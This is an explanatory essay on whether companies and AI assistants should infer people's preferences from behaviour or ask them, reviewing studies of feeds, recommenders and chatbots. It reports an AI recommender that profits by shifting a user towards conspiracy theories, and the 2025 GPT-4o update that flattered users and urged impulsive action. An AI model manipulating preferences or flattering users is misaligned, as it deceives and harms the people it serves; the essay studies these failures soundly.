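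Websites don't always respect people's answers to consent prompts. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 sites in which 12% sent a consent signal before the visitor had made a choice. People have little reason to think carefully about a question if the company may ignore their answer.

### Bad questions or a bad method?

Most of this evidence is about badly designed questions. Companies hid the option they didn't want people to choose, ticked boxes in advance and sometimes collected the data anyway. When people did make detailed choices, their answers contained information that an "accept all" button can't record. In Farronato and colleagues' study, a small minority of participants accepted only some kinds of cookie. Of these, 83% allowed cookies that remember preferences or make a site work, but only 7% allowed those that select and measure advertisements.

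Better consent banners would still waste people's time. In the study by Farronato and colleagues, participants spent about seven seconds on each banner. If every website had one, someone who visited 53 sites a week would lose about six and a half minutes, worth roughly $4. The researchers estimate that the best banner would leave each user about 80 cents a week better off than under current American practice, provided users understood what happens when they close it. Letting people choose once in their browser would be worth another $3.70.

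That estimate ignores how one person's data affects other people, and it uses participants' choices to infer what tracking is worth to them. But most of the gain comes from the time saved, and 62% of participants said they would prefer a browser setting to a banner on each site. The EU's member states rejected the browser setting.

The failure of cookie banners is good evidence against asking the same question on every website, but weak evidence against asking people what they want. A banner on a typical British site in 2019 listed 315 outside companies, and studying the list usually made no difference to the page a visitor saw. But when an assistant asks a traveler whether they want a quiet hotel or a central one, a careful answer can get them a better room.

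## Why behaviour does not settle what a person endorses

A company with a long record of someone's choices may think it doesn't need to ask what that person wants. An economic theory seems to support this. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without making claims about their minds. On this theory, a traveller who books a central hotel when she could have had a quiet one for the same price reveals that she prefers the central one.

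Revealed preference theory requires a person's choices to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the usual test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a traveller books a central hotel when a quiet one is available, she must never choose the quiet one over the central one when both are available. Sensible people can fail this test. In one of the entry's examples, a man stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He could still have tea, but he has learned something about his friend from the new offer.

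Passing the consistency test doesn't prove much either. Someone who always books the first hotel on a site that always lists central hotels first will consistently choose central hotels, whether or not they care about location.

Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the traveller's bookings match her preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the opposite view, that preferences are real states of mind. A company can ignore this dispute if it only wants to predict bookings, but if it says it gives people what they want, it is claiming more than that it can predict what they do.

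### Impulse, habit, ignorance and the menu

People often click on impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals, especially those people produce in large numbers, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Someone can click on 50 videos in the time it takes to decide whether to spend the evening watching videos. A system that learns from the clicks has 50 pieces of evidence about the person's reactions and one about their considered view.

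Habits save people the effort of deciding again. A woman who began booking central hotels when she travelled to see the sights may keep booking them when she visits her sister. Her bookings are good evidence of what she wanted when she formed the habit, but weaker evidence of what she wants now.

Choices also depend on what people know. Two travellers with identical tastes may book different hotels if one of them wrongly believes that the subway stops at midnight, and neither will book a hotel they have never heard of.

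The company has most control over which options the user sees. A travel site decides which hotels to show and in what order, so it can't tell from a booking whether the traveller would have preferred a hotel it left out.

More data would not correct these errors, because they are not random and so do not tend to cancel out. If a site always puts central hotels first, a million bookings contain the same bias as a thousand.

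### Opposite goals that fit the same choices

A company could try to estimate people's errors along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a goal plus a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and contains all of the person's biases:

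$$\text{planner}(\text{goal}) = \text{behaviour}$$

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, which can fit any goal under some assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. A traveller who always books central hotels over quiet ones could prefer central hotels, or could prefer quiet ones and consistently choose against that preference.

| Explanation | Value of central | Value of quiet | How she chooses |
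|---|---|---|---|
| She likes central hotels | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| She likes quiet hotels | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes the central one whatever the values |

All three explanations predict the same bookings. No further booking could rule out that she always chooses what she likes least, absurd as that seems, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

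Experiments can settle some narrower questions. A booking site could shuffle its list to find out whether a traveller picks central hotels or just the first hotel on the page. But if she always picks the first one, she may trust the site's ranking and be glad to follow it, or she may be too tired to read further. The site still has to decide whether to treat her behaviour as a preference or a mistake.

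Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols, so the original and reversed explanations are about equally simple. An explanation with no goal is about as simple as any can be. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Choosing the simplest explanation can therefore favour a wrong one.

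Without further assumptions, no way of acting on the traveller's behalf can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one. The observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. This makes the reversed explanation, that a person always chooses the worst option, unlikely, since doing so takes as much thought as choosing the best. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. A hotel booking made after an hour of comparison would count for more than one made in 30 seconds.

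Asking requires assumptions too, because an answer is also a kind of behaviour. In principle, "I'd like somewhere quiet" could come from someone who always says the opposite of what they mean. But it is usually safer to assume that people mean what they say about hotels than that they would endorse whatever they picked from a list the company arranged. The traveller can also correct the assistant if it misunderstands the answer.

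### The user who scrolls and the user who decides

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach. The host means well, and the researchers likewise assume that the platform cares only about its users' happiness. Any harm in their model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from advertising or any other commercial motive.

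Suppose a user views two items on one feed, each worth 1 to them, and ten items on another, each worth 0.2. Each item takes time that the user values at 0.5. The user's net value is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = +1$ from the first feed and $10 \times (0.2 - 0.5) = -3$ from the second. But a company that measures engagement by items viewed will choose the second feed, because the user views five times as many items on it.

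The model explains how someone could end up viewing ten such items. It divides the user into an impulsive part, which reacts to each item, and a reflective part, which decides whether to open the app and when to stop. The reflective part gets value $v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants another with probability $q$. The impulsive part moves on to the next item with probability $p$, whether or not the reflective part wants to, and each item costs $W$ in time. On average,

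$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective part wanted. The second covers the extra items, which take time and have no value to it. With $v = 1$, $W = 0.5$ and $q = 0.5$, the reflective part wants two items. The ten-item feed could be the same two good items followed by eight worthless ones, for an average value of 0.2.

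| Probability $p$ that impulse takes over | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 8/9 | 10 | −3 |

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective part can foresee the average result of a visit, so it would never open the ten-item feed. If a company kept making its feed harder to leave, engagement would rise from two items to four, then suddenly fall to zero as the user quit. The researchers prove that when only $p$ changes, the most engaging feed people will still open gives them a net value of zero.

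A feed worth −3 can therefore keep its users only if they misjudge it. Someone who expects to stop after three items every evening but stays for ten will keep coming back. If people learn from such evenings, fewer will return, and the company can detect the problem from that drop but not from the length of visits.

Engagement can also be a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it gives users nearly the best possible result if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether these conditions hold, a company could ask a small sample of users how satisfied they were and how long they had meant to stay. If people are less satisfied after longer visits, the company should rely less on viewing time. It could use a few answers to interpret millions of behavioural records, so asking may be worthwhile even if each answer is expensive.

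In the model, only the reflective part's preferences count as the user's real ones. This is also a normative assumption, and it can be wrong. For example, someone who stays for a third silly video may simply be enjoying it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An assistant can influence the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it relies on the New York traveller's record of five central hotels in six trips. It puts central hotels first, and she books the first one out of habit. After four trips like this, her record is nine out of ten, and the assistant's estimate of the chance that she wants a central hotel has risen from 83% to 90%. Its predictions have come true, but it has learned nothing new about what she likes.

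Her tastes may also change to match the prediction. *Constructive Alignment* reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. If she had no strong view about hotels, four more stays in the centre could lead her to prefer staying there.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system could gain by changing someone's preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. He would score the first one −100 and each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three gives a total of

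$$-100 + 100 + 100 = +100$$

A system that maximises his total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him to conspiracy theories, even though he objects at the start, and its later records will show that he enjoys them.

Making the system plan only one step ahead would remove this incentive but not others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust in the platform later, so a system that ignores later effects has a stronger incentive to show it.

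Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and find problems with all of them. Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if the system meets him before he believes in conspiracies, but if it meets him afterwards, it will try to keep him as he is. Serving his final preferences lets the system manipulate him in any way, as long as he ends up pleased. A third rule allows only actions that leave him no worse off by the standards of every person he might become. That is safer, but in Bob's case it prevents the system from taking any action.

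*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a partial remedy. Before releasing a recommender, designers predict how it would change users' preferences and penalise changes outside a range they consider safe. In simulations, the penalties kept preferences closer to that range. But designers still have to decide what is safe, and they have no direct record of people's true preferences to check the predictions against.

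Questions can change preferences too. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. An assistant that offers a choice between "quiet" and "central" may likewise lead the traveller to think those are the two things that matter.

### The case for trusting choices

People's answers sometimes describe who they would like to be. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines someone who insists they love classical music, but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. A music service that took this person at their word would probably choose badly. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who exaggerates their love of classical music may still know whether they would enjoy a particular film, and *You Know What You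 Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

Endorsed preferences are also hard to determine. The Stanford entry notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what someone would prefer after ideal deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Ten minutes with a map might persuade the woman to stay near her sister in Queens, and after another ten she might remember that the last visit went badly and change her mind again.

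This is a strong objection to any company that claims to know what its users would ultimately want, but a weaker one to asking them. An assistant can tell that a choice made with a map is better informed than one made without it, even if it can't tell where the user's reflection would end.

Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

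A company has an extra reason to be careful, because it could defend almost any profitable recommendation by saying that users would endorse it on reflection. Outsiders could at least check a record of clicks. But a feed that follows clicks still influences people's choices, because someone at the company has to decide how much each kind of click counts and what appears at the top of the screen.

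### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, even endorsed ones, are an incomplete guide to what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually build that ranking from reasons, such as wanting to be honest or to look after a relative, but the ranking doesn't include those reasons.

Sometimes people's reasons don't produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. A system that gives each option a single score will still pick one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade comfort against time or money,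 but they object to extending those scores to the rest of a person's life.

More information helps the traveller who was wrong about the subway, but it may not help someone whose tastes have adapted to an addictive product or an oppressive household. That person could know all the facts and still want the same things.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers of general-purpose assistants aim for the ideal of a good assistant instead of preference satisfaction. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps them understand a hard choice without making it for them, and lets their values change without manipulating them. Society would have to agree on what this ideal requires. Until it does, developers will largely decide for themselves, and they have a commercial interest in what they decide.

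Reasons are also more useful than rankings in new situations. The woman chose a hotel in Queens to be near her sister, which gives an assistant no reason to book her a room far from the centre of Boston. An assistant that had only her booking history might do so. She could explain her reason in one sentence, but the assistant might need bookings from several more trips to infer it.

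## What experiments find when inferred and endorsed preferences are compared

Researchers can't observe endorsed preferences directly, so they compare people's behaviour with measures that should come closer to those preferences. They have asked people which posts they want more of, which articles they would ideally read and which values matter to them, and have let them set limits on their use of an app. Each measure has faults. People may give a respectable answer instead of a true one, or set a limit they later think was silly.

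### Tweets people wanted more of

In early 2023 Twitter, now X, offered its users two timelines. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the other showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 806 American users. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's engagement timeline, and got the ten latest tweets from followed accounts from Twitter's data service. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

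The engagement timeline's tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological timeline's, but its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, the overall difference is equivalent to 5 in every 100 tweets moving up a step, for instance from "indifferent" to "yes", and the political difference is equivalent to 14 in every 100 moving down a step.

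Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement timeline, but users rated it only slightly better overall and worse for political tweets. Its political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Across all topics, the engagement timeline made readers feel happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

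Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. After reflection, people might stand by that selection or be embarrassed by it.

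The researchers partly fixed this by putting the less hostile tweet first when two had the same score, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without making the timeline more one-sided. They had very few tweets to choose from, and half of those had been selected for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the engagement timeline has shown them, so the algorithm had already influenced both timelines. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

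### Posts people argue with

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests why political posts did badly. It compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' personal values. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), participants completed a survey based on a standard psychological list of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then assessed which values the posts in each person's feeds expressed.

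Most posts from the accounts people followed fitted their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a Fast Company Middle East article by members of the research team, attributes this to replies. People liked plenty of posts they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to, and replies influenced the algorithm more than likes did.

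404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. But in figures from the time of X's 2023 code release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If 1,000 interactions consisted of 68 replies and 932 likes, the replies would carry a weight of $68 \times 27 = 1{,}836$, or about two thirds of the total. X may have used different weights when the researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, but a rare action can dominate a ranking if the company gives it enough weight.

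The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and least likely to promote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, its choices would conflict more with the values of people on the left, whatever they replied to. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might argue more with posts they dislike.

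A post can also clash with someone's values without being unwelcome. A person who cares about the environment may think it worthwhile to read and answer people who don't. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more tweets like a given one, which is a better test of whether a post is unwelcome than a list of values, and they found a smaller problem with this question.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He said that X had increased the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If so, X greatly improved its inferences without asking users anything, by changing how it interprets replies.

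Other researchers have asked users about their values and ranked posts by the answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users could set weights on different values and get feeds that reflected them. These feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. A values survey is therefore a workable alternative to ranking by engagement, although a feed that matches someone's values may not benefit them.

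### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, studied what happened after people read a system's recommendations. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people said how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used the answers to train two kinds of model, one to predict actual preferences and one to predict ideal ones.

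They then recruited 6,488 new people, who went through 42 of the posts and indicated which articles they felt like reading now and which they would save for later. The researchers did not ask them about their ideals. From these reactions, the models predicted how much each person would actually want to read each of the ten remaining articles, and how much they would ideally want to. One group got the article with the highest predicted actual preference, another got the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, and a third got a random article. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to, so the researchers could compare everyone's reactions.

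The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed. For instance, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
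| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

A company that chose between these systems by clicks would pick the one that left people feeling less well off. The choice would also depend on how the company earned its money. Recommending articles based on people's ideal preferences produced 23% fewer clicks, which would hurt a site that sells advertising, but raised the amount people said they would pay by 19%. The payment figure is weaker evidence than the click figure because nobody had to pay.

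People may also have felt that finance tips ought to make them better off, and answered accordingly. They reported their reactions right after reading one article, and Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether anyone's finances improved. The enjoyment scores are also a reason for caution, because someone who reads for fun at the end of the day may fully endorse reading about the scandal.

Both models beat random recommendations on every measure, including how well off people felt. If the three groups were the same size, the two models also picked the same article for about 40% of the people who got a personal recommendation. Even a system designed only to recommend what people feel like reading will therefore sometimes recommend articles that match their ideals.

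The experiment also weakens the case against inference. The company in this scenario never asks new users what they would ideally read, but it predicts this well enough to make a difference because 898 other people answered the question. Its mistake would be to train the model on answers to a different question.

### Teaching Facebook's model a different question

Meta has done something similar on a much larger scale, surveying Facebook users on how well short videos match their interests. It sorted their ratings, from 1 to 5, into good and poor matches and compared them with the rules it had previously used to infer interests. According to Meta, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time when the old rules classed a video as a good match. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

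Meta also published the percentage of good matches each method found and how often each method was right overall. Together, these percentages imply that about 393 of every 1,000 videos were good matches.

| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Good matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Good matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Poor matches mistaken for good ones | 191 | 151 |
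| Correct overall | 595 | 715 |

Labeling every video a poor match would be useless for making recommendations, but it would have been correct 607 times, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The old rules therefore provided little information about people's interests.

The new model still relies heavily on behaviour. Its inputs include the main system's predictions of what each viewer will do, such as liking or sharing a video, and it is trained on survey answers to learn how those predictions relate to interest. Meta therefore already had much of the information in its behavioural data, but misinterpreted it under the old rules.

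In a test with more than 10 million users, Meta's new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8%, and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Khambatta and colleagues' model of ideal preferences, by contrast, reduced clicks. Meta asked users how well videos matched their interests, which is closer to asking what they enjoy than what they endorse. A video about celebrity gossip can match someone's interests perfectly even if they would ideally watch something else. A company that profits from engagement has more reason to ask users about their interests than about their ideals.

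### Time people planned to spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured how much total time people wanted to spend on social media, which a question about a single video can't show. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which the researchers counted as social media.

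Some participants could set daily time limits for each of these. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it on the spot, so they were deciding how long to spend before the next video was in front of them. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% did, and average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The effect lasted for all 12 weeks, so it wasn't just due to novelty. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

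Paying to lock an app is also a behavioural signal, and it shows that the person wants to use the app less. The time they spend on the app suggests instead that they want to use it as much as they do. Anyone who relies on revealed preferences has to decide which of these choices better reflects what the person wants.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers offered people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, which suggests that those minutes were worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used social media 12 minutes a day less than other participants, so some of their earlier use had apparently been habit.

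Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 of the roughly 155 minutes a day people spent on social media, or 31%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, while the experiment measured the 22-minute effect of limits directly.

Many participants were far from the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the survey before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Viewing time is therefore a good guide to what some people want but a poor one for others, and a company can't tell from the total alone which group someone belongs to. It could learn more by asking each person once how long they mean to spend.

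The financial loss from these extra minutes was small, at an estimated $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents for each unwanted hour. People can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. The study cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, compared with a total loss from overuse of about $20 billion.

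Self-reported wellbeing improved only slightly when people cut back. The payments raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The time limits had a smaller effect that could have been chance. People may therefore care about having their plans for their own time respected even if it doesn't make them noticeably happier, at least within a few weeks.

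Participants joined through Facebook advertisements during the pandemic. The researchers guided them through setting limits, so a limit that people had to find in their phone's settings would probably have less effect. However, the estimate of overuse rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the American population. Short videos have also become far more common since 2020 and may be harder to stop watching.

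### Past choices against written instructions

In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, the AI agent that saw a person's past choices was right 74% of the time, only slightly more often than the one given written instructions (71%). An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time.

Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, because each agent had only 13 choices to predict, so getting one more right raised its score by almost 8 points.

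But Ellis and Huang also found a pattern. Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and takes the $30. The same person then has to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and takes the chance of $40. Many people choose this way, but it conflicts with the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk. Let $u$ be the value of each prize to the person, with nothing worth zero. The two choices imply

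$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2\,u(40) > 0.25\,u(30)$$

Multiplying the second inequality by 4 gives $0.8\,u(40) > u(30)$, which contradicts the first. The experiment gave people four chances to make an inconsistent pair of choices like this. The two agents did about equally well for people who made none. Each inconsistent pair lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices.

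The advantage of watching people was therefore largest when it was least clear that they would endorse their choices. Someone who learns that their two choices contradict each other might decide that one was a mistake. An AI agent that copied the mistake would still count as successful if the person made it again. The person might equally stand by both choices because they value certainty. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make contradictory choices have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they leave cases where stated and revealed preferences diverge to future research.

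Choices between lotteries also avoid most of the problems that make behaviour a poor guide to what people want. Participants had no feed to scroll through and no company deciding which option to show first, and they got statistics on each lottery to help them decide. If past choices had predicted later ones poorly under these conditions, they would be of little use in any setting.

When people had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance. Letting users decide whether an assistant should ask or watch might therefore not make it more accurate, although they may have other reasons to want that choice, such as privacy.

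An assistant with both kinds of evidence must also decide which to trust. When the two agents disagreed, Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the instructions and the past choices. This agent sided with the instructions 67% of the time when it used Anthropic's Claude, but only 49% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the companies train their models. If they are right, a developer's training can determine whether a person's words or actions take priority without the developer or the user noticing.

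### Asking better questions

People's written instructions in the lottery experiment averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words. The AI-written instructions that closed the gap with past choices were six times as long. Stated preferences may therefore be weak partly because people are asked to write down everything that matters without help.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether helping people describe what they want makes a difference. The researchers asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own. An AI system then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for, suggesting topics and raising awkward cases. For example, someone who wants light-hearted humour may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. The others got similar guidance but revised their descriptions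 alone.

The researchers built two feeds of real posts for each person, one from their first description and one from their final description. Among those who were interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from their final description, 29% preferred the feed from their first, and 23% had no preference. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly between their two feeds. Interviews helped most when the first description had left out something specific to the person, and participants didn't find them significantly more burdensome or frustrating.

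Two feeds based on what the same person said they wanted can therefore differ enough that the person prefers one. This means an experiment that compares behaviour with stated preferences partly tests how well the researchers asked. Still, 29% of people liked the interview-based feed less, so asking more questions doesn't always bring an assistant closer to what someone wants.

People's requests also depend on whom they are asking for. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for an imaginary person, partly to discourage answers that would make the participants look good. Participants chose more reliable sources than those in a feed designed to maximise engagement, and found the result more satisfying. But they also kept some posts for being entertaining or relevant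 to the imaginary person. The study excluded people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common a mismatch is.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots raise the same problem, because people can enjoy answers that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made its answers flattering and too agreeable. The answers also validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

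Developers train a chatbot by scoring its answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and adding up the weighted scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

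Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main score and a thumbs-up from 70% of users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 on the main score and a thumbs-up from 90%. If $w$ is the weight on thumbs and the main score has the remaining weight, the totals are

$$\text{frank} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.7w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w$$

The frank answer wins as long as $w$ is below 60%. Above that, training will favour flattery, even though users haven't changed their minds about either answer. The same can happen if several small changes each take a little weight away from the main score.

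OpenAI had chances to notice the flattery before the release. The model's results on standard tests looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

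The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. Netflix could have had the same problem if it had tested its recommendations only by counting what people watched. The experts helped because they judged something different, whether the model behaved as it should.

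Thumbs ratings are a form of explicit elicitation, so OpenAI was asking users for their preferences rather than guessing because asking cost too much. The question cost little to ask, but people who like a reply in the first few seconds don't necessarily endorse its advice. The person with the café could judge the advice better a year later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

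Tolety and colleagues argue that personalising chatbots with today's methods will "almost inevitably" make them flatter people. They expect the problem to be worst for questions without a clear right answer, where nobody can check the reply against the facts. OpenAI's experience supports the warning but not the claim that flattery is almost inevitable, since OpenAI says its main score had previously kept it under control. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The ratings may be better for catching bad answers than for choosing between two that people like.

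Memory could make flattery worse, because an assistant that knows a user's opinions can agree with more of them. OpenAI saw this happen in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general. It called its explanation of the update an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes.

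### Where inference works and where it fails

The table starts with the settings where inference did best. In the first row, no separate measure of endorsement exists.

| Setting | Measure of endorsement | How well inference did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lotteries | None, only later choices | Slightly better than written instructions | Good for predicting choices, silent on endorsement |
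| Short videos on Facebook | Rating of how well a video matches the viewer's interests | Poorly with old rules, better after training on survey answers | Very large test, but run by Meta and closer to enjoyment |
| News articles | Feeling better off and that time was well spent | Well when trained to predict ideals, worse when trained on what people felt like reading | Large randomised experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, immediate reactions only |
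| Tweets in general | Wanting more tweets like it | Slightly better than showing the latest tweets | Careful audit by Milli and colleagues, at one point in time |
| Time on social media | Limits people set in advance | Well for some people, but 31% of use was unwanted on average | Strong experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but the 31% depends on a model |
| Political tweets | Wanting more tweets like it | Worse than showing the latest tweets | Same audit, and Epstein and colleagues found a related mismatch with values |
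| Chatbot answers | Expert testers' doubts and OpenAI's later judgement | Usage and thumbs both missed the flattery | One company's account of one update |

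## Whether cheaper asking changes what companies do

If companies infer preferences because asking costs too much, they should ask more as asking gets cheaper. Language models are beginning to make this testable by lowering the cost of asking. An assistant can now write a question to suit one person's request and act on an answer such as "somewhere quiet, but I'll be out until midnight". Companies used to need staff to read such answers.

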